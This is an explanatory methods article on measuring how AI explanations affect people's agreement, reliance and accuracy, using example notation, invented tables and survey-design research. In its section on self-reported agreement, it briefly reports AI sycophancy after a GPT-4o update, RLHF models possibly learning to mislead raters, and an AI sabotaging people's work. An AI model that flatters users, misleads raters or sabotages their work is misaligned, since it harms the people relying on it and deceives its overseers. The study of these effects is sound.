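# Measuring whether AI explanations persuade: agreement ratings, performance tests and the effect of explanations seen earlier

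## What agreement ratings and performance tests measure

An AI explanation is the text or picture that a system gives with an answer to show why the answer is right or how the system arrived at it. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of advice-giving software and noted that an explanation can help people decide better or can push them towards one particular choice. Researchers test explanations by asking people whether they agree or by looking at what people do after seeing the explanation.

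A participant in an online study might see a claim (lightning never strikes the same place twice), a language model's verdict that the claim is false, and two sentences of explanation about tall buildings, followed by the question "Do you agree with the model's answer?" She ticks "agree".

A participant who agrees with an AI system's verdict about lightning may have read the explanation about tall buildings, considered it and found it convincing, which is probably what the people running the study would like to conclude. She may instead have skipped the explanation and accepted the verdict because it came from an AI system, or she may have known about lightning since school. The twenty earlier items, each with its own fluent explanation, may also have made her readier to accept this one. Her recorded answer would be the same in every case, and several of these causes can easily combine in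 a real person.

People's existing beliefs can greatly affect how often they agree with an AI. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) compared people who did a task in its ordinary form with people who did an anonymised version, in which their everyday intuitions didn't help. People doing the anonymised version agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those doing the ordinary one.

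### Terms

An *agreement rating* is a person's report, usually on a numbered scale, of how much they agree with an answer or its explanation. A *performance-based measure* scores what people do, such as whether they switch their answer, get it right, or correctly predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected both kinds from the same users. The users rated, on a seven-point scale, whether explanations showed why the system "thought what it did". They also predicted the system's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the change in their accuracy was the performance score.

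The *persuasion effect* is the change that the current item's explanation makes to a person's judgement of that item. The *exposure effect* is the change that explanations seen earlier make to the same judgement. For the lightning claim, the persuasion effect is the change caused by the sentences about tall buildings, and the exposure effect is the change caused by the previous twenty explanations.

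*Deference* means adopting an answer because of who gives it, regardless of the reasons that come with it. People bring prior deference to the study, so it is present on the first trial, while learned deference grows during the study. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave each participant advice on five questions. They found that people relied heavily on AI advisers in the early trials and stopped only when they got evidence of mistakes. That pattern looks more like prior deference than learned deference.

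*Reliance* is the share of trials on which a person's final answer follows the model's. High reliance is fine if the model is usually right, so it needs to be read alongside *truth sensitivity*, which is how much more often people follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on half the items. Someone who follows it on 90% of the items it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a reliance of 70% and a truth sensitivity of 40 points. Someone who follows it on 70% of each has the same reliance but a truth sensitivity of zero. In a real case, participants in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) judged boxes that a model had placed on images as its explanations. They agreed with 80% of the well-placed boxes and 18% of the misplaced ones, a gap of 62 points.

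A *bare recommendation* is the model's answer without any reasons. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, it was a single line reporting which option the assistant gave as correct. An *empty explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, as in "The claim is false because the evidence does not support it." The literature calls such text placebic, by analogy with a placebo, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes it as often restating known facts or tautologies. *Ground-truth feedback* means telling participants the correct answer after each judgement, so they can check the model against it. People often don't have such feedback outside the laboratory.

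The remaining terms concern how a study assigns people to conditions. In a *crossover design*, each person completes both conditions, half of them in one order and half in the other. The design is common in medicine. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that each participant serves as their own control, so a trial can in theory reach the same precision with half the sample or less. *Carryover* is an effect of one condition that persists into the next condition the same person completes. Drug trials often leave a "washout" period for the first drug to wear off, but an explanation someone has understood probably won't wear off in the same way, so crossover designs can give biased estimates here. A *first-block analysis* uses only the first condition each person completed, which avoids carryover but discards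 half the data.

### What rests on self-reported agreement

Much of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from agreement ratings. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory evidence that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs. It notes that researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them the AI's text or let them talk with the AI, and then ask again. One experiment in the summary had 76,977 participants and found a shift of 12 percentage points on policy issues. Another, with 108 participants, counted errors instead of asking for opinions, and found that an AI system trying to sabotage people's work raised their error rate by 40 points.

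Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, give a rough idea of how often studies measure attitudes rather than behaviour. They pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, of which ten measured an attitude, one an intention and one a behaviour. Their choice of outcomes does not explain the imbalance, because they took from each study the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that existing work "overwhelmingly measures people's attitudes, not their behaviour".

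The usual method is to have people rate their agreement before and after an exchange. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people rated their attitude to a policy on three sliders from 0 to 100, had an exchange with a chatbot, and answered the same three items again. The average rose from 50.06 to 60.73. Subtracting the first rating from the second accounts for each person's initial belief, but it does not separate reasons from deference, because both influence the second rating.

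Comparing ratings before and after a conversation does not account for earlier exposure either. Someone who has already had several persuasive conversations may give the same first rating as a newcomer but then change it by more or less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), most of the people being persuaded took part in several conversations. The researchers did not ask them whether their partner was a human or an AI, partly because the question could have affected later conversations. An earlier conversation could presumably affect later ones too.

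Jones and colleagues think that this literature neglects trust in the persuader, and that its estimates of influence could be too low or too high as a result. Single short encounters will understate a system's influence if people come to trust systems they use often, and overstate it if people are good at noticing which systems are unreliable, because a single short encounter gives them no chance to notice.

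What an agreement rating measures also matters because companies train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs with higher predicted scores. The language model can therefore learn to produce whatever inflates the ratings.

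OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, but the update also included several other changes, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the clicks alone.

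*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that approval does not simply teach flattery. In three large sets of human preference judgements, people preferred the more validating response in a pair more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreeing with the user was the right thing to do. However, in one dataset, Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

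A better-known result is weaker evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 points while barely improving correctness. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, suggest that major bugs may account for much of the finding. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

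*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters who work under the same conditions may all lean in the same direction. The standard quality check measures whether raters agree, so raters who share a bias pass it. Reading a long run of explanations from the same model would be one such shared condition, if earlier explanations do move later ratings.

### Four agreement rates

Let *Y*(*e*, *h*) be the agreement rate, the share of judgements on which people agree with the model's answer. Here *e* is 1 if the current item comes with an explanation and 0 if people see only the answer, and *h* is 1 if they saw explanations on earlier items and 0 if they did not. For example, *Y*(1,0) is the agreement rate when people who have seen no explanations before get one now.

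The notation is a version of a standard one. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022) writes *Y*ᵢ(*z*_A, *z*_B) for the outcome that person *i* would have under each combination of two factors, then averages over people. Each of the four rates therefore describes how the same population would respond if everyone were in that cell. If the experienced raters volunteered for a second study because they like AI, their responses will differ from newcomers' partly because they are different kinds of people. No individual can supply all four outcomes at one moment, since someone who has seen twenty explanations can't go back to having seen none.

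With that in place, the quantities to estimate are:

- persuasion effect = *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)
- exposure effect = *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)
- interaction = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,1) + *Y*(0,0)

The interaction is the whole difference *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) minus both the persuasion effect and the exposure effect. It also equals an explanation's effect on experienced raters minus its effect on fresh ones. The table below uses invented numbers.

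| | Bare recommendation (*e* = 0) | Explanation (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters (*h* = 0) | 50% | 60% |
| Experienced raters (*h* = 1) | 62% | 72% |

The persuasion effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the exposure effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. The interaction is 72 − 60 − 62 + 50 = 0, so an explanation adds 10 points whether or not the reader has seen explanations earlier.

Suppose a company keeps a panel of experienced raters who always see explanations, and recruits newcomers to judge bare answers as a control group. It compares 72% with 50% and announces that its explanations raise agreement by 22 points. The explanations on those items account for 10 of those points. The other 12 come from explanations of other items, which the panel had read earlier. If the company had instead given explanations to the newcomers and bare answers to the panel, it would have compared 60% with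 62% and concluded that explanations slightly lower agreement. Both comparisons are wrong because *e* and *h* change together. Comparing along either row of the table gives the correct effect of 10 points.

That last convenience depends on the interaction being zero. If the bottom right cell were 66%, perhaps because experienced raters had stopped reading the reasons, an explanation would add 10 points for fresh raters and 4 for experienced ones. The interaction would be −6, and the company's comparison would give 10 + 12 − 6 = 16. No single figure would then describe the effect of an explanation. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, returns to the definitions of the statistician Yates, who called the average of a factor's two separate effects its "main effect". Here that would be 7 points, which matches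 neither group. Yates thought that when an interaction exists, people will usually want the effect of each factor both with and without the other. For a chatbot that people consult every day, the 4-point effect on experienced raters is probably the more useful figure.

Real tables like this are less tidy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports how often people agreed with an AI fact-checker, with and without an explanation of its verdict. It divides people by whether they already knew something about the claim, rather than by earlier exposure. Among people with some knowledge, agreement was 53.5% without an explanation and 55.3% with one. Among people with none, it was 55.7% and 59.2%. Agreement was therefore 1.8 points higher with an explanation in the first group and 3.5 points higher in the second, an interaction of 1.7 points. Each cell had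 between 206 and 338 responses, and familiarity made no statistically significant difference to agreement, so the interaction may well be noise.

Even if the four rates were known exactly, some causes of agreement would remain mixed together. In the invented table, 50% of fresh raters agreed with a bare recommendation, but some of them would have given the same answer without the AI. If 38% of a separate group chose that answer on their own, the recommendation would have added 12 points, mostly through deference, since it came with no reasons. The 10-point persuasion effect also mixes causes, because the look of an explanation may be enough to sway some readers. If an empty explanation raised agreement from 50% to 56%, the actual reasons would account for only 4 of the 10 points. The 12-point exposure effect could be learned deference, or people could have learned something about the subject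 from the earlier explanations.

The letter *h* also covers any earlier exposure, whether people saw one explanation or fifty, and whether those explanations were sound or bad. Jones and colleagues used advisers who were right all of the time, half of the time or never, and this notation treats all three the same. The figure of 12 points is not an estimate of the true value. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* found that the order in which people met correct and incorrect explanations had at best a limited effect on their agreement, though early failures may have made them rely on the model less.

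### The same table for test scores

Under the definitions, *Y* can be an agreement rate, an average rating on a seven-point scale, the share of correct answers, or people's accuracy at predicting the model. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) collected six responses on every trial: whether the person accepted the recommendation, answers to two questions about the explanation that had right and wrong answers, and three ratings, including one of how well people felt they had understood. A researcher could make a separate four-cell table for each response.

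Whether to use ratings or performance is a separate question from whether earlier explanations have contaminated the comparison. Switching from ratings to test scores addresses a real problem with self-report, since *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found correlations of at most .24 between people's ratings of explanations and their ability to predict the model, but it doesn't remove the effect of earlier explanations. People who have read them may do better on the current item as a result, and in a careless comparison that improvement will be counted as an effect of the current explanation, as the 22 points were. An agreement rating gives a good estimate of the persuasion effect on agreement as long as the people with and without explanations have the same history of earlier explanations.

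Some studies set out to measure the exposure effect. Shymanski and colleagues had people practise on ten scenarios about the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, and then tested them on ten more. Everyone saw the correct ages after each practice answer. During practice, one group also got useful explanations, another got empty ones, and a third got none. Nobody got explanations during the test. Subtracting the test score of the group that had no explanations from that of a group that had them gives *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0), where *Y* is a performance score and *e* = 0 now means no help at all. If the difference is positive, people learned something they could use. The same difference in agreement ratings can be positive even when people have only learned to agree.

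## Writing the agreement question

The participant who read about lightning ticked "agree" when asked "Do you agree with the model's answer?" She might well have answered differently if the researchers had asked whether she agreed with the explanation, or how convincing she found it. Anyone designing such a study has to decide what people will judge, which response options they get and when they answer.

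### What to ask about

Someone who reads an AI's answer and its explanation can judge at least four things.

| What people judge | Sample question |
|---|---|
| The answer | Is the model's answer correct? |
| The truth of the reasons | Is it true that lightning often strikes the same tall building more than once? |
| The support they give | Suppose the reasons are true. How strongly do they support the answer? |
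| The system's reliability | Out of ten claims like this one, how many would the system judge correctly? |

These judgements can easily differ. If the explanation is that every storm follows the same path as the last one, the verdict on the lightning claim is still right and the reason would support it if true, but the reason is false. If the explanation is that lightning is hotter than the surface of the Sun, the verdict is right and the reason is true but irrelevant to where lightning strikes. A participant who has known about lightning since school can accept the verdict while thinking that the system is usually wrong.

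A wrong answer can also come with an accurate explanation. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people evaluate a model's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. When asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". The explanation highlighted words in the text that said he was posthumously declared the dynasty's founder, so a participant could reasonably agree with the explanation and reject the answer. Pafla and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking "Do you think the AI answer is correct?" Anyone who chose "no" had to supply the right answer, and a separate question measured participants' confidence.

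Everyone can also respond to a question about the answer, including people who saw only a bare recommendation and have no reasons to judge. If the only question is about the reasons, two of the four agreement rates are missing and the persuasion effect can't be calculated. Questions about the reasons are still useful for finding out why people agreed, but they should come afterwards because they may prompt people to reread the explanation more carefully than they otherwise would.

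A question that doesn't mention the model may be better still. Participants can answer "Is this claim true or false?" whether they saw an explanation, only a recommendation or no AI at all, and the researcher can then work out who agreed with the model.

### Response options

Agree/disagree scales are popular because the same options fit any statement, but it is often unclear what "disagree" means. A participant might disagree that "the explanation is very convincing" because she thinks it is worthless, or because she thinks it is only fairly convincing. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, recommend options that match what the researcher wants to know. Here the question would be "How convincing is the explanation: not at all, slightly, fairly, very or extremely?"

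A better-known problem is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Saris and colleagues note that more than a hundred studies have found it, and describe three explanations. Some people agree out of politeness, some assume that the researchers believe the statement and defer to them, and some take the shortcut of looking for reasons to confirm the statement, which is easier than looking for reasons to reject it. In a study of AI explanations, researchers can't tell from an "agree" alone whether someone wanted to please them or was deferring to the AI.

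Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree statements with matched options by asking the same people in 14 European countries about doctors in both formats. They estimated each question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's actual opinions rather than from random error or the format. For two of the three questions, quality was about .75 with matched options. It was about .4 when people agreed or disagreed with statements about what doctors "usually" do, and about .2 when the statements said "rarely" instead. On the third question, whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, quality was only .21 even with matched options, probably because patients don't know. Quality is likely to be low for obscure claims in a fact-checking study too, whatever the format.

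Other evidence is more mixed. In *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 20 experiments. Four found more acquiescence with agree/disagree questions and four found no consistent difference. On validity, three favoured matched options, six found no consistent difference and none favoured agree/disagree. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that there is little evidence that matched options improve data quality. Matched options still seem the safer choice because they take almost no extra effort.

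It is also hard to predict who will acquiesce. In *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, Cruz et al. reanalysed one dataset without 14 of its respondents and found the largest bias among people with a postgraduate education, although survey researchers have long thought that less educated people acquiesce most.

If acquiescence is equally common in both groups, a study that compares them will slightly underestimate how persuasive an explanation is. Suppose 20% of people agree with everything, and an explanation raises agreement among the rest from 50% to 60%. Overall agreement then rises from 60% to 68%, so the study finds an effect of 8 points instead of 10.

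Acquiescence that grows during the study is a more serious problem. Dykema and colleagues point out that a run of agree/disagree questions lets people memorise the pattern and may encourage less thoughtful answers. Raters who have read twenty explanations may therefore agree more because they have used the same scale twenty times, which would look like an effect of seeing the explanations. To rule this out, the comparison group should answer the same twenty questions about recommendations without explanations.

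Researchers can estimate acquiescence by reversing the statement for a random half of participants. Suppose 68% of one half agree that "the model's answer is correct", while 52% of the other half disagree that "the model's answer is wrong". Without acquiescence, the two figures should match, apart from chance. If the bias is equally strong in both versions, the corrected rate of agreement with the model is the average, 60%, and acquiescence raises agreement with either statement by 8 points.

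A forced choice ("Which of these two explanations is more convincing?") removes the option to agree with everything. But it gives only a relative result, since participants must choose one explanation even if both are terrible. It also can't measure a persuasion effect, because nobody judges the claim without an explanation.

Asking for a probability ("How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the model's answer is correct?") detects smaller changes than asking whether people agree. Someone who moves from 55% to 75% would have ticked "agree" both times. The main difficulty is that people may choose 50% to mean "I have no idea".

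Unlabeled numbers cause problems on shorter scales too. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) interviewed people about their answers on a seven-point scale. Some who described themselves as neutral had chosen 5, although the midpoint is 4. The researchers then gave every point a verbal label.

### Rating once or twice

Researchers can ask people to rate their agreement only after seeing the explanation, or both before and after. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, call the second option a pre-post design. Its main advantage is that accounting for people's initial beliefs gives a more precise estimate of the explanation's effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, calculated that detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) would take about 1,000 people with a single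 rating and 200 to 600 with two.

The timing of the first rating also affects what the change in ratings measures. If people first rate the claim before seeing the model's verdict, the change includes the effects of both the verdict and the explanation. If they first rate it after the verdict but before the explanation, the first rating already includes most of the verdict's effect. In both cases, some people should rate the claim twice without seeing an explanation, because being asked again may itself change their answer.

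The drawback is that the first rating can keep the second close to it. A participant who has just put a slider at 40 may start from 40 when she answers again, or may stay near it to avoid seeming inconsistent. Saris and colleagues cite work suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes of other questions to forget their first answer. In studies of AI explanations, the second rating usually follows within about a minute.

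The *Solomon four-group design* can show whether giving a first rating changes the explanation's effect. Half the participants give a first rating and half don't. A random half of each group then gets the explanation, and everyone gives a final rating. Researchers calculate the explanation's effect on final ratings separately for each group. If the explanation adds 10 points among people who skipped the first rating and 7 among those who gave one, the first rating has reduced the effect by 3 points.

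Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, used this logic with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Three of their experiments had the four groups just described. In one, people learned how little the US spends on foreign aid; in another, they learned which party supported importing medicines from Canada; and in the third, they received a favourable or an unfavourable message about genetically modified food. The table shows each effect in points on a 0–100 scale, first without an initial rating and then with one. For medicines, the effect is how much the information widened the gap between the parties.

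| Experiment | AmeriSpeak panel | Prolific panel | Lucid panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Imported medicines | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| Genetically modified food | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |

In all nine comparisons, the effect was smaller when participants also gave a rating beforehand, but only three of the differences were individually statistically significant. Clifford and colleagues had found no significant difference in six smaller experiments. Jordan and colleagues still recommend two ratings for most purposes, even in very short surveys, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

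That advice probably holds for a simple test of whether an explanation persuades. It is less reliable for a study of earlier exposure, where people may give a first rating on each of twenty items and get better at repeating themselves as they go. A full Solomon version of the four-cell table would need eight groups. If that is too expensive, a single rating with more participants is better.

Asking people afterwards whether the explanation changed their mind is a poor substitute for measuring the change in their ratings. In one experiment by Clifford and colleagues, many of the students whose ratings had changed said their opinions had stayed the same.

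### Guessing what the researcher wants

A participant who rates a claim, reads an AI's case against it and then rates it again can easily guess what the study is about. *Demand effects* occur when people guess the hypothesis and answer in ways that help confirm it. Someone who wrongly guesses that the study is about catching AI mistakes may instead become unusually critical.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this directly in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them the hypothesis. If participants generally wanted to help confirm the hypothesis, the effects should have been larger among those who knew it. Mummolo and Peterson found little sign of that.

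In the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), the researcher Sood gives a less reassuring explanation for the absence of demand effects. People who barely read the instructions will not act on a hint about the hypothesis, so the result may only show that participants were inattentive. Inattention is common on some panels. Jordan and colleagues excluded about 12% of their Lucid respondents for failing at least two of six quality checks, compared with under 1% on Prolific. A study of explanations depends on people who do read, and they may be more open to demand effects than the average participant.

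The evidence suggests that experimenter demand effects are usually modest. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the research with a focus on experimental economics and concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. A demand effect that raises agreement equally with and without an explanation also cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other.

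When doubts remain, researchers can calculate lower and upper limits for the effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) does this in seven experiments by creating demand on purpose. In a study of explanations, the researcher would tell some participants that she expects them to agree with the model and tell others that she expects them to disagree. Suppose that, among people who see an explanation, 63% of those told to expect agreement agree, and 58% of those told to expect disagreement do. Among people who see no explanation, the rates are 52% and 48%. If these hints are at least as strong as anything participants would have guessed for themselves, the agreement rate without any demand is between 58% and 63% with an explanation and between 48% and 52% without one. The persuasion effect is then at least 58 − 52 = 6 points and at most 63 − 48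 = 15 points.

### Single questions and validated scales

Many studies measure things like trust or understanding with one question that the researchers wrote themselves. The question may be good, but researchers can't tell from its answers alone how well it measures what they intended. If they ask several questions on the same subject, they can at least check whether the answers correlate.

The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. Schuff and colleagues developed a six-question scale for how predictable a system feels to its users, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". They chose the six from 60 candidates with the help of experts, interviews and a survey of 200 people. The average correlation between the six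 was .804, so alpha is 6 × .804 / (1 + 5 × .804) = .961, which is very high. In a second study with another 200 people, alpha was .874.

A high alpha shows that people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, but it doesn't show why. In all six statements, agreeing means calling the system predictable, so a participant who agrees with everything scores high on all six. This habit of agreeing, called acquiescence, can therefore raise alpha.

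Alpha can also be acceptable when the questions measure several different things. Schuff and colleagues gave the same participants an existing questionnaire about trust in systems, and its alpha was .78. But its hierarchical omega, which estimates the share of variation in total scores due to a single factor common to all the questions, was only .10, so a single "trust score" from that questionnaire would be hard to interpret.

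A validity check tests whether a scale measures what it should. Schuff and colleagues showed people five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes, and some versions were more predictable than others. The version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores on the scale. Acquiescence alone could not produce this effect. But in the second study, adding randomness to a system that classified restaurant reviews made people worse at predicting it without lowering their scores on the scale. The scale measures how predictable a system *feels*, as its developers intended, and its correlation with correct predictions was only .05.

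Questionnaires about persuasion have the same limits. In *Is Two Better than One?*, Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018) had virtual characters recommend films. The study used nine questions from the 21-question Perceived Persuasiveness Questionnaire, some of them adapted to the task. Reliability figures for the original may not apply to a changed version, so researchers should recalculate them. Participants also ranked the films before and after the recommendations. They rated characters as persuasive when the characters spoke to them directly, but their rankings changed most when they watched one character persuade another.

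A long scale is rarely practical for measuring the persuasion effect, because six questions after each of twenty explanations would make 120 questions. One question about the answer is enough if people respond to it for many claims, since the researcher can average over the claims and check how consistent the responses are. The researcher can give a validated scale for trust or predictability once, at the end, where it can't influence the ratings.

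## Testing what explanations do to people's answers

Suppose a participant says the claim about lightning is true, reads the model's verdict and explanation, and changes her answer to false. A researcher can record that she changed her mind without asking her how convincing she found the explanation. But the change improved her answer only because the model was right, and the researcher would have recorded the same change if the model had been wrong.

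Switching and reliance measure influence, which harms people when the model is wrong, while accuracy measures whether people benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tested whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice.

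### Switching and changes in confidence

To measure switching, researchers ask for an answer, show the model's answer and then ask again.

- switching rate = items on which people change to the model's answer ÷ items on which they first disagreed with it

Some studies divide by all items instead, but the result then depends on how often people disagreed with the model in the first place.

Some people would switch even without advice, because someone who is guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this happens from people's confidence in their first answer. If confidence *c* runs from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty), a person answering a two-option question switches by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. It is as if they keep their answer with probability *c* and otherwise pick one of the two options at random. Someone who is 90% confident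 would switch by chance 5% of the time, and someone who is 20% confident, 40% of the time.

Correcting for chance can lower the result a lot. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues tested persuasion on questions that people had been unsure about, so the chance rate averaged 40%. In total, 79% of people switched, which was 39 points above chance.

The formula treats the second answer as a fresh guess, but people tend to stay close to their first answer, so the true rate of chance switching is probably lower. Researchers could measure that rate directly with a control group that answers twice without advice. The correction matters less when researchers randomly assign people to see either an explanation or a bare recommendation, because chance switching should be about equally common in both groups and mostly cancel out.

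A count of people who switch to the model's answer leaves out those who move only part of the way towards it. Researchers can include them by measuring the change in each person's confidence on a scale from −100 (certain that the model is wrong) to +100 (certain that it is right).

- change in confidence = (confidence in the model's answer afterwards − confidence in it before) ÷ 2

Jones and colleagues divide the difference between the two scores by two so that the result also runs from −100 to +100. If the model's verdict is that a claim is false, a participant who is 40% confident that it is true starts at −40. If the explanation reduces her confidence to 20%, she ends at −20. The difference of 20 is halved to a change of 10 points, although she still thinks the claim is true. If she instead ends up 60% confident that the claim is false, she ends at +60 and the change is 50 points.

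This measure relies on people reporting their confidence accurately, and it can't detect an increase in someone who already feels certain that the model is right. Like switching, it also gives the same score whether people are persuaded of something true or something false.

When answers are numerical, researchers can measure reliance with the *weight of advice*. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), it is the only one of the usual measures that works for such answers.

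- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees the model's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure is undefined if her first estimate matches the model's, and very erratic if the two are close.

### Reliance and accuracy

Researchers can calculate reliance, the share of final answers that match the model's, without asking people for a first answer. But it also counts matching answers that people would have given anyway.

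Asking people how much they rely on the model is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance had a correlation of .425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. On two-option items, people are correct when they follow the model's right answers or reject its wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of items that the model gets right, *H* the share of its right answers that people follow, and *F* the share of its wrong answers that people follow. Then:

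- reliance = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*
- accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

The table below uses invented numbers for a model that is right on 70% of items.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers followed (*F*) | 50% | 75% |
| Reliance | 71% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 70.5% |
| Truth sensitivity (*H* − *F*) | 30 points | 15 points |
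| *d*′ | 0.84 | 0.61 |

With explanations, reliance is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 = 85.5%, and accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 25 = 70.5%. A company that measured only reliance could truthfully report that its explanations raised acceptance by 14.5 points, even though they made its users slightly less accurate. The users would have scored nearly as well, 70%, by accepting every answer without reading anything.

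Accuracy alone can also mislead, because large effects can nearly cancel out. With explanations, people followed the model's right answers 10 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 25 points more often. Since the model was right 70% of the time, the first change added 0.7 × 10 = 7 points to accuracy and the second removed 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, for a net drop of half a point.

This balance depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right on 90% of items, explanations would raise accuracy by 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 points. With a model that was right on half of the items, they would lower it by 7.5 points. Researchers often include many wrong answers to study how people handle them, as Pafla and colleagues did by making half of the answers wrong. Such a study can find that explanations reduce accuracy even if they would improve it in ordinary use.

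People's accuracy can rise without their getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, which on its own adds about 3.5 points to accuracy. People overrode only 38–40% of the wrong advice, with no detectable difference between those who saw explanations and those who didn't.

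### Truth sensitivity

The simplest measure of truth sensitivity is the difference *H* − *F*, which fell from 30 to 15 points in the example. However, this difference can change merely because people become more willing to accept whatever the model says.

Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the theory, each of the model's answers seems more or less credible to a participant, and she accepts those above some threshold. Right answers seem more credible on average, but some wrong ones also pass her threshold. The measure *d*′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average credibility of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations.

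- *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. In the example, *d*′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 without explanations and 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61 with them.

If the explanations had only lowered people's thresholds, *d*′ would have stayed at 0.84. People who followed 90% of the right answers would then have followed 67% of the wrong ones, and the simple difference would have fallen from 30 to 23 points even though they were as discerning as before. In the example they followed 75% of the wrong answers, so they also became less discerning. This calculation assumes that credibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, which may not be true.

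Researchers can calculate the willingness to accept answers separately.

- response bias = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative value means that people lean towards accepting the model's answers. In the example, explanations moved it from −0.42 to −0.98.

Both versions of truth sensitivity can reflect what people already know rather than help from the model. A person who ignores the model might get 70% of items right, whether the model is right or wrong. Her answers would then match 70% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Her truth sensitivity would be 40 points and her *d*′ would be 1.05, both higher than for either group in the example.

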